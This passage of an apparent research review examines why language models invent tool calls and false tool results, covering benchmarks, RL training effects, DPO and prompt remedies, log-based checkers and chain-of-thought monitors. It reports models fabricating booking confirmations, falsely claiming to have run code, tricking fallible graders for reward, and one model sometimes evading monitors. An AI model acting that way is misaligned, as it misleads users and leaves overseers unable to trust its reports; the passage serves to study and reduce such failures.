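Yin and colleagues took 349 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had GPT-4o write two requests for each. Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which left 296 tools. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, uses each tool twice:

- In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use the tool by name, but the prompt describes no tools at all.
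- In the irrelevant-tool test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the prompt offers a single tool that can't do it.

DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. It counted a response as an invention if the model called a tool, claimed to have one that was missing, or answered as though it had the information. Saying no suitable tool was available counted as correct. Yin and colleagues checked some of the judgments by hand and agreed with the "vast majority", but give no figure.

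The score therefore counts both invented calls and invented results. When a user asked for a restaurant's address through a missing tool, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The model hadn't issued a call, so a harness would have had nothing to reject.

The prompts also encourage the model to call a tool. In the no-tool test, the user implies that the tool exists. In the irrelevant-tool test, the system prompt explains how to call functions and doesn't mention declining. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't mean that a model invents tools that often in ordinary use. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, Akash and Gupta counted calls to nonexistent tools in BFCL's multi-turn conversations. They found none in 2,599 calls by five versions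 of Anthropic's models, and the highest rate among six Qwen3 models was 1.87%.

### Training on tool tasks and on mathematics

For their main experiment, Yin and colleagues reproduced ReCall, a method that uses GRPO to teach a model to reason and then call tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require several calls, and rewarded it only for the outcome.

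The model became better at using tools. Its average reward on held-out SynTool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, and its BFCL multi-turn score rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But its rate of invented calls also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% in the irrelevant-tool test. When a user asked the model to move $500 between two accounts and it had no tools, it wrote a `transfer_money` call and said this would transfer the money.

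Scores on two tests of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 percentage points, so a general decline in that ability doesn't explain the change.

The reward is a more likely cause. It gives no credit for declining to make a call and doesn't penalize a wrong one, so it favors guessing whether or not the model reasons first.

To find out whether the tool data caused the increase in invented calls, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, whose mathematics problems involve no tools. Invented calls again rose in both tests as training went on, though Yin and colleagues show the increase only in a graph. In one example, a user wanted to change a project's end date, but the only available tool changed a vehicle's route. The mathematics-trained model called that tool and entered the project's timeline number as the route's name.

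So the effect doesn't depend on tool data. But this experiment also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the reward, because every GSM8K problem has an answer. Both kinds of training teach a model that a definite response is always possible.

### Reasoning models compared with their counterparts

*The Reasoning Trap* also compares eight pairs of existing models. Distilled models learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives the rate of invented calls first with less or no reasoning, then with more.

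| Comparison | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: Instruct → distilled | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: Instruct → distilled | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B: thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B: thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B: Instruct → Thinking | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B: Instruct → Thinking | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
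| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2: Instruct → Thinking | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The rate went up in all 16 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if reasoning had no effect. The individual gaps are less convincing. With 296 requests per test, a rise from 4.1% to 5.4% means about 16 cases instead of 12.

Only the two models with a thinking switch allow a clean comparison, because the same network answers with and without written reasoning. The models in each of the other pairs were trained differently, so they differ in more than the amount of reasoning. Of the four gaps measured in the two switchable models, only one is clearly too large for chance. When Qwen3-8B had an irrelevant tool, turning thinking on raised its invented calls from about 107 to 168.

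The choice of model also makes a bigger difference than most of these gaps. Kimi K2 with reasoning invented calls in 4.4% of no-tool cases, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without reasoning did so in 34.8%.

### Training with and without the reasoning step

The experiment most relevant to the paper's claim repeats the SynTool training without the reasoning step, keeping the data, reward function and training settings the same.

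| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Calls without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, then calls | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the large increase in invented calls is associated with the reasoning step, not with reinforcement learning in general. But the model without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the model with reasoning, so it may invent fewer calls because training changed it less.

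Some of the effect remains after roughly adjusting for reward. In the no-tool test, inventions rose by 1.1 percentage points for each 0.01 of added reward without reasoning, and by 2.4 points with it. This adjustment assumes that inventions rise in proportion to reward, which nobody has shown. A better test would compare the two models at the same reward, using the reasoning model from earlier in training, when its reward was only 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a copy every 100 steps, so this comparison could be made.

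An earlier version of the paper claimed to demonstrate "a causal relationship" between reasoning and invented calls. The published abstract says only "associated", although the conference's web page still has the older abstract. I would say the training as a whole caused the increase, since the same model invented far more calls after it than before, but the experiments don't establish that the reasoning was the part responsible.

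### What changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for traces of the effect in the network itself. They recorded the activity in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B before and after the mathematics training, and compared the two with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each version of the model, a matrix records how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the two matrices,

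$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely two such matrices agree. A value of 1 means that training left the pattern of similarities unchanged.

The value stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers on requests from the tool tests. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the training disturbed how the model represents tool requests in particular.

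The comparison lacks a control, though. Tool requests differ from the training data in many ways, and requests for a translation or a recipe might have shown the same drift. The paper's own appendix gives another reason for doubt. In the model trained on SynTool, the value fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers for tool tasks and mathematics problems alike. This was the model that reached 90.2% and 100% in the tests, and it showed no drift specific to tools. (The tool tasks in that analysis came from SynTool and not from the tests, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

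A further analysis used a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a response was correct or invented. The classifier did best on the late layers of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but the reported scores there correspond to an accuracy of only roughly 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Activity would be expected to differ somewhat just before a model writes two different responses, so this result shows where the effect appears but doesn't explain what causes it.

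### A prompt and a round of DPO

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the SynTool-trained model. One was a sentence in the system prompt telling it to use only tools that the prompt provided. The rate of invented calls fell only from 90.2% to 87.5% when the model had no tools, and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one. The weak result with the irrelevant tool is partly due to the instruction, which did not forbid calling a tool that the prompt provided.

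The other remedy was DPO. When the needed tool was missing, the preferred response was to admit this, and the rejected one was to make up a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response was to call it correctly, and the rejected one was to refuse. Invention rates fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the SynTool reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

DPO removed a little over 60% of the invented calls that reinforcement learning had added, but also almost half of the gain in reward. After DPO, the model still used tools better than the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but invented more calls.

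The published abstract concludes from these results that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". One prompt and one DPO result for a single model are limited evidence for such a broad claim. An unavoidable trade-off would mean that no training recipe can improve one measure without harming the other, and showing this would require testing at least a range of data mixtures and training strengths.

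### Why Relign seemed to avoid the trade-off

Relign lowered invented calls while its pass rate rose, but the two experiments differ in almost every way that could matter, so this may not be a direct counterexample.

| | Relign | DPO in *The Reasoning Trap* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B, which invented about half of its calls | Qwen2.5-7B after training that never rewarded declining |
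| Training | SFT that included deferring, then DPO | DPO alone |
| Measure of usefulness | Pass rate, with deferring as a pass on unsolvable tasks | Reward on tasks that the available tools can solve |
| Test prompt | Explains how to defer | Does not mention deferring |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how usefulness is measured. SynTool has no unsolvable tasks on which deferring could count as a pass, so becoming more cautious can only lower a model's score there. On solvable tasks alone, the first version of Relign also passed slightly fewer than its baseline, so the two studies' findings are more consistent than their headline results suggest.

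The starting models matter as well. *The Reasoning Trap* applied DPO to a model that had just been trained for SynTool reward, and used that same reward to measure how much performance the model lost. Further training toward almost any other goal might have lowered the score. Yin and colleagues could test this by running DPO on pairs unrelated to missing tools.

The missing SFT stage is another possible cause, since SFT accounted for most of Relign's improvement. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar pattern for hallucination in general, which tended to increase with either SFT or reinforcement learning alone but could decrease when training combined them.

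The tests also cover different errors. SimpleToolHalluBench measures only whether a model refrains from calling a tool. RelyToolBench, Relign's test, also covers mistakes in how a model uses a tool, although *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that RelyToolBench can't distinguish wrong parameter names from wrong values. To settle the matter, researchers could apply Relign's full recipe to the SynTool-trained model and score it on both benchmarks, counting solvable tasks separately.

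### Unanswerable problems in the training data

If the reward is the main cause, rewarding the model for declining should prevent much of the damage, even if it still reasons. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

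After training on ordinary data, the models almost stopped declining to answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by removing a condition or making it vague. On these, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any answer earned 0. The table compares training on the ordinary data with training on this mixture.

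| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems (%) | Declined, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Correct on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

One of their examples resembles the booking without a date. A problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard no longer contained enough information to identify the erased number. The model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture worked out that two quantities were unknown and declined to answer.

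Both models reasoned and were trained with reinforcement learning. A tenth of the data caused the difference between them, which is strong evidence that training for reasoning doesn't have to make a model invent tool calls.

The remedy lowered accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems by 3 to 10 percentage points. The smallest model learned almost nothing when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30%. A 50% share lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%. A manual check also found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini had edited were not properly unanswerable.

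The results on factual questions need more caution than Shi and colleagues give them. They argue that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also made them decline questions such as where all aliens live. But none of the factual questions they tested had answers, so a model that declined everything outside mathematics would score 100%.

None of these experiments involved tools. The equivalent for tool calls would be to remove the needed tool from a tenth of the SynTool prompts and reward the model for pointing out that it is missing. It would matter when this reward was introduced. Before the SynTool training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded correctly to 65% of the no-tool requests and 45% of the irrelevant-tool ones, so GRPO would have plenty of good responses to reinforce. After the training, the model never responded correctly to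 the irrelevant-tool requests, so GRPO would have no good responses to reinforce there.

### Evidence from other studies

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments in *The Reasoning Trap*. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts the paper's results and attributes them to rewards that give no credit for declining. He adds no experiments, but cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets on which training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models.

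Studies that switch reasoning on and off in newer models have found mixed results. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about what it could read in its context from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its error rate on questions about what would happen next from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. A model can check whether `book_flight` exists by reading the tool list in its context, so these results suggest that reasoning could help it notice when the tool is missing.

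*CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, found that thinking improved most models, though not Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. In one failure, a model with thinking on assumed it had already called a tool, so it never did. Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes factual questions that a model answered correctly without thinking but wrongly with it, often after phrases such as "But wait".

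Reinforcement learning on tool tasks doesn't always increase invented calls. With *MATCH*, for example, irrelevance detection improved. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that calls to undefined tools fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after GRPO. Its developers also listed the valid tools at every step, had the harness return an error for unknown names, and included recoveries from such errors in about 5% of the SFT examples. They measured these safeguards and GRPO together, so the drop can't be credited to GRPO alone.

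## Invented tool results and false reports of tool use

The rewards, penalties and preference pairs described so far mostly apply to the model's calls. But a model can make the right call, get nothing useful back, and still tell the user something false. In the no-tool test of *The Reasoning Trap*, models invented results for tools they didn't have. Models also invent results for tools that exist but fail.

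### A correct call followed by a false report

Suppose the user asks the travel assistant to book a flight from Vienna to Lisbon on 14 November. The model calls `book_flight` with the right cities and the right date. The booking service has a fault, and the harness passes this back to the model:

```json
{"status": "ok", "data": {"confirmation": null}}
```

The model replies that the flight is booked and that the confirmation code is QX7L2M, but there is no booking. An honest reply would be that the tool returned no confirmation, so the booking may have failed.

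The table shows how different rewards would score the two replies.

| Basis of the reward | False confirmation | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference call | 1 | 1 |
| F1 over calls | 1 | 1 |
| The five-part reward of *Synthesize and Reward* | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Whether the booking is in the airline's database | 0 | 0 |
| A judge that sees only the reply | Probably high | Probably low |
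| A judge that sees the reply and the tool's result | Low | High |

Each of the first four rewards gives the two replies the same score. If the tool had returned an error, the five-part reward would have been about 0.17 lower for both replies, because it checks whether calls run without errors.

GRPO also applies the advantage from a correct booking to the report that follows it, so the update can make an invented code more probable. It can do the same for an honest report after a correct booking, so on average, rewarding calls leaves the ratio of false to honest reports roughly unchanged.

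Rewarding a model for its final answer can make invented results and false reports more common, because a lucky guess after a failed lookup gets full credit and admitting the failure gets none.

### False claims by o3

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. A reward that scores tool calls does not apply to such a claim, because the model made no call.

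OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up past experiences. It suggests that models can learn this behavior in reinforcement learning, because an answer that tricks a fallible grader earns a high reward. The judge in the table above that sees only the reply can be tricked in the same way.

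### How the tool's response affects the report

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated what a model does after a correct call. They wrote 1,024 requests for values held in fictional internal systems, such as an account balance or a flight's status. Each request came with a single tool, which was the model's only way to find the value. The harness forced a call on the first turn and allowed more on the next two, but every call returned the same unusable result. The researchers varied the kind of failure and kept the system prompt the same.

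Two of the eight kinds of failure had the status "error". The other six had the status "ok", but the value was missing or unusable.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its responses. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined for a false reason, such as claiming that it couldn't access balances when the tool provides them. Some requests were for a field that the tool did not offer, so a model could truthfully decline them. Sethi and colleagues excluded these from the main analysis, which covers the remaining 688 requests, 86 for each kind of failure.

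The table shows the share of dishonest responses under two system prompts. One did not mention the tool's output, and the other instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt (%) | Prompt to use the tool's value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Value corrupted | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Value out of date or unavailable | 7.0 | 18.6 |
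| Needed field missing | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Response cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Server error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| All failures | 10.2 | 14.1 |

Under the second prompt, none of the 172 responses to an announced failure was dishonest, compared with almost 19% of responses to the other failures. The model could evidently report a failure when the status showed one, but it often made mistakes when it had to infer the failure from the data.

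The overall rate overstates how often the model made up a believable value, because Sethi and colleagues also count responses that repeat unusable text the tool returned, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". A user can see that something is wrong with that answer. The rates are highest for redacted and corrupted values, where such text replaces the answer, so many of these cases may be of this harmless kind. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is far more dangerous, and the published rates don't separate the two.

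Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated more when prompted to use the tool's value, by 6 to 17 percentage points. All four models date from 2025 and none was the strongest of its time, so these rates may not apply to current frontier models. The judge came from the same family as the main model. One person checked its labels on only 30 responses, though it had caught all ten fabrications among them.

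The prompts developers use in practice don't solve the problem. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building assistants, and none included instructions for handling a failed tool. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, 24.7% of responses were dishonest, although that test used a recorded call instead of a live one.

### A required status line

The most effective remedy in these experiments was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The addition also listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of 688 (14.1%) to 6 (0.9%). Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a status to declare, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the prompt needs to name an acceptable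 alternative to answering.

Every tool in the benchmark fails, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the status line makes a model reject values it should use. To find out, a developer would need to run the same requests with working tools and count how often the model wrongly reports a failure.

The same problem affects the proposal to use the line as an automatic detector. At least 99.7% of the responses that declared FAILED were honest, while almost half of those that left the line out contained fabrications. The line is therefore useful for finding fabrications when a tool has failed, but a FAILED declaration could never be wrong in this test. Some responses correctly declared FAILED and then gave the user a false explanation.

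The addition helped less with the frameworks' own prompts. On the half of the domains that Sethi and colleagues held back for testing, dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt, but only from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents' prompt.

### When part of the data arrives

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four agents and found that they fabricated most often, in 38.3% of runs, when given incomplete but plausible data. This seems at first to contradict Sethi and colleagues, who found that cut-off responses were the safest of the unannounced failures.

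The difference probably comes from what remained after the cut. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the response ended before the requested value, so the answer was visibly missing. In the other test, the tool might return half the rows of a table, which still allowed a normal-looking calculation. One agent added up these rows and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

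The two papers agree about failures that a model can't overlook. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure, compared with 53.4% when a service required a login.

Fabrication rates also varied by agent, from 5.5% of runs for the one based on DeepSeek to between 19% and 26% for the other three. Claude Haiku recovered from failures almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so skill at working around a fault doesn't guarantee an honest report. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* emphasizes that the type of fault explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model does. But the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation, so most of it comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

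### What developers train and measure

OpenAI has described its training against false reports in more detail than most developers. According to the GPT-5 card, it gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks were of three kinds:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access
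- questions that required a tool, such as web browsing, when OpenAI had disabled the tool or made it return error codes
- requests from which OpenAI had removed something essential, such as an image the user asks about.

This puts the reward on the report. In the booking example, the honest reply would earn it and the false confirmation would not.

The table gives OpenAI's own measurements of how often each model's responses were deceptive.

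| Test | o3 (%) | gpt-5-thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47 | 17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87 | 9 |

These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built, the rate of correct abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. That benchmark mostly concerns questions, not failed tools, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the training generalizes poorly. The two models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI gives no results for a GPT-5 model without this training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

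The 61% for o3 is surprising next to Gemini 2.5 Flash's perfect record on announced failures. The gap may exist because a model can often produce a plausible answer to a browsing question from memory, whereas Sethi and colleagues asked for values in fictional private systems. The rewards o3 received in training may also have favored confident answers. Because the tests and definitions differ, the figures can't show which explanation is right.

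OpenAI also measured deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use, using a monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labeled conversations, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of all deceptive responses. If those rates hold for real use, the true figures are about 4.6% and 2.0%. These figures cover every kind of deception, including minor cases, so the share that involved false reports of tool use is smaller.

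OpenAI has continued to test for this. Its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the GPT-5 deception tests and adds two behaviors that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One is called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". As the name suggests, the model does call a tool, so checking only whether some tool ran would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has separate evaluations for "Blocker Deception" and a "Broken Search Tool".

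The closest figures for Anthropic's models come from the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized by an outside writer in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on requests that needed a capability it didn't have, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model. It scored 93.8% on requests that referred to missing context, up from 80.8%. These are also Anthropic's own measurements, and they cover missing tools and inputs more than tools that fail during a task. The summary describes honesty as a core objective in the model's training.

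*Honesty & Hallucinations* also reports that earlier Claude models had written made-up blocks of tool results. The model receives real results as text too, so it may treat a made-up block as evidence in later steps. A harness can easily detect these blocks because it has its own record of what each tool returned. It can also stop the model's output at the end of each call so that the real result comes next.

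### Checking a report against the tool log

A checker can also use that record to verify the model's final report. The harness logs every call with its arguments, status and result. The checker splits the report into claims and looks for support for each one in the log. For a claim that the model booked a flight, the log must contain a successful call to `book_flight`, and any confirmation code in the report must appear in that call's result.

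How much the checker has to do depends on the false claim:

| False report | What the log contains | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The model says it ran code | No call | Look for a matching call |
| The model gives a made-up confirmation code | A call to `book_flight` that returned null | Look for the code in the result |
| The model gives the total of half the rows as the total of all rows | A read that returned half the rows | Compare the number of rows returned with the number in the table |

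A simple program can do the first two checks. The third is harder because 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows in the log, so a program that only repeats the calculation will accept it. The check also requires the number of rows in the table, which the log may not record.

A simple check that looks for each reported value in the log can also reject correct reports, because the model may have rounded a number, converted a currency or combined two results. Rewarding only exact matches would discourage sensible rounding, as happened in the chemistry study. A language model can judge such cases better than a program that compares text, but its mistakes introduce errors into the reward.

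*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reduces the difficulty by giving the model a predetermined failed tool result, which is the same every time a task is run. The evaluator also has a description of the evidence that would justify a claim of success, any feasible way to recover, and the partial help the model could safely give. The evaluator can then judge the model's report separately from its skill at choosing tools or trying again. This works well for testing, but someone has to prepare the description for every task, and there is nobody to do this for a live conversation.

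### Rewarding admissions without rewarding excuses

A grader that rewards a model for admitting failure should also check the log to confirm that the failure happened and that the model had no reasonable way around it. If the grader rewards any admission, a model can earn the reward by claiming that a tool failed when it worked, or by giving up after one error that a second attempt would have fixed.

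Simulated errors let developers detect invented results and false reports with less work, because they know which tools are broken. Each request can appear twice, once with a working tool and once with a broken one. The working version keeps the model from learning to report a failure every time.

The results above also suggest which errors to simulate. If training includes only error codes, the model can learn to check only the status field, which Gemini 2.5 Flash already did almost perfectly. Such a model would still treat the booking with a null confirmation as successful. Developers should therefore include empty, redacted and outdated values with the status "ok", as well as partial data that looks complete.

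Sethi and colleagues propose using their status line as a training target but did not train any models. With paired requests, a program could reward FAILED when the tool is broken and OK when it works. The program would still need to check the rest of the reply, since a model can correctly report a failure and then give a false explanation for it.

They also suggest having software turn unannounced failures into announced ones before the model sees them. For the travel assistant, the harness could require every successful booking to include a confirmation code and change the status to "error" if the code is null. Their results imply that this would prevent many false reports without any training, although they haven't tested it. The check would not catch a correctly formatted but outdated value unless the tool also returned the time of the last update.

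### What a judge misses when it sees only the final answer

A judge that reads only the reply can't tell a genuine confirmation code from an invented one. Checking the facts independently doesn't fully solve this, because a model can correctly guess that a flight is on time and still falsely claim to have looked up its status.

Such a judge will also miss false excuses that sound honest, such as "I am not able to access account balances." To recognize this as false, the judge needs the schema, which shows that the tool provides balances, and the log, which shows that the call failed for another reason. Judges can also mark truthful refusals as false. Sethi and colleagues' judge did this for some requests for a field the tool didn't offer, and their annotator rejected all ten such labels in the sample.

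Existing judges do poorly at detecting false claims of success. Sethi and colleagues cite a study in which no judge scored above 0.65, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

In tests that OpenAI added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, monitors that could read the chain of thought, or everything the model wrote, were substantially more informative than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. These tests covered many kinds of safety-relevant behavior besides false reports. In the booking example, the chain of thought might mention the null and include a plan to make up a code anyway.

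That advantage may shrink as models change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI now monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behavior. Checks against the tool log are less vulnerable to changes in what the model writes in its reasoning, because the harness writes the log and the null stays in it regardless.

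## Whether reliability carries over to new tools, formats and environments

A developer who trains a model to ask about missing dates uses particular tools, one format and one harness, but the finished assistant will be used with different ones. The table lists six ways deployment can differ from training and what the learned behavior may depend on in each case.

| Change | In the travel assistant | What the behavior may depend on |
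|---|---|---|
| Unseen tools | The developer adds `book_ferry` | The tools in the training data |
| New schema | `departure_date` becomes `day` inside a nested `itinerary` object | Familiar names and shapes |
| Different harness | The new harness rejects extra keys that the old one silently dropped | Mistakes the training harness forgave |
| More tools | The model chooses among 300 tools instead of three | Short lists |
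| Longer tasks | A group tour needs twelve bookings | Short conversations |
| Failing tools | `book_flight` returns nothing | Tools that always worked |

Researchers can compare a model before and after training only if they have its weights and can afford to train it, which mostly limits them to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can test deployed frontier models but can't isolate the effect of any one part of their training. They therefore can't tell which part caused a failure, or whether training that works on small models would also work on frontier models.

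### What the common tests count

BFCL has two irrelevance categories, one with standard prompts and one with prompts from real users. In both, a model passes if it makes no call. The test doesn't check the text of the reply, so an invented booking confirmation passes, and so does an honest refusal. BFCL's multi-turn conversations with a missing function or parameter are harder to pass by doing nothing, because a later turn supplies what was missing and the model then has to act.

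In ToolBeHonest, a test from 2024, models must judge whether a task can be solved with a given list of tools and, if not, identify what is missing. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite scores of 37% to 45% for frontier models, but these date from the test's launch and are weak evidence about current models. The test is also static, so it can't measure how a model reacts when a tool turns out to be unsuitable partway through a task.

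Most tests run each task once. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, also has a score for repeated trials called pass^k, which estimates how often a model would succeed in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If the model succeeded in $c$ of $n$ trials, the task's score is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all ways to pick $k$ trials in which every pick is a success. The benchmark then averages this over tasks. A model that succeeds in seven of eight trials scores 0.875 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=4$ and 0 for $k=8$.

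Suppose the assistant books correctly 90% of the time on every task, and its attempts are independent. The chance of eight correct bookings in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the $k$ attempts succeeds, which is almost certain with eight attempts.

A model with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on a task in all eight runs, of anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if the model fails every task 10% of the time, and 90% if it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. A developer can find and block a task that always fails, but when every task fails occasionally, any booking could go wrong. A single run per task can't distinguish these cases. The new whole-benchmark results below all come from single runs or plain completion rates, so they don't show how consistent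 the models are.

### Training on 20 servers and testing on other tools

*Synthesize and Reward* trained models on one set of environments and tested them on several others, which makes it a useful test of how models handle unseen tools. Abdelaziz and colleagues also varied the training data to keep the models from relying on familiar lists. They added three to eight unrelated tools from other servers to 40% of the conversations they generated. In 30%, they removed the lists of allowed values from the schemas, so the models had to work out valid values from the descriptions.

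Tasks that use new tools can still be of a familiar kind, though. BFCL's multi-turn conversations mostly involve a file system, a trading account, travel bookings and a vehicle, and the training library has a server for each. The airline and retail parts of τ²-bench also resemble servers in the library, and only its telecom part seems to have no counterpart. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from training.

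| Model | BFCL multi-turn | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +10.2 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.9 | +6.0 | +5.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.7 | +10.0 | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | +0.1 | +14.0 | −1.8 | +7.0 |
| Average | +3.7 | +7.8 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

The models gained as much on telecom as on retail and BFCL, so there is no sign that training helped only in familiar domains. But the telecom gain could be chance. Telecom has 114 tasks, or 456 across the four models, which together solved 82 before training and 99 after. Even the best model solved only about a quarter of the telecom tasks.

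The gains may also be slightly inflated. At the highest of the three learning rates that Abdelaziz and colleagues tried, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B scored much lower on multi-turn benchmarks than before, and they then chose a lower rate for each model. If they used the test scores to choose, the models had an advantage they wouldn't have in a truly new environment.

Varied data alone did not make the skill carry over, since SFT on the same examples mostly lowered τ²-bench scores.

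These scores measure whether the model completes a task, not whether it asks instead of guessing. In Kovalenko and Redchych's shop test, the basic training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate, but the model also made more destructive calls without confirmation. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the training transferred well.

### Longer conversations

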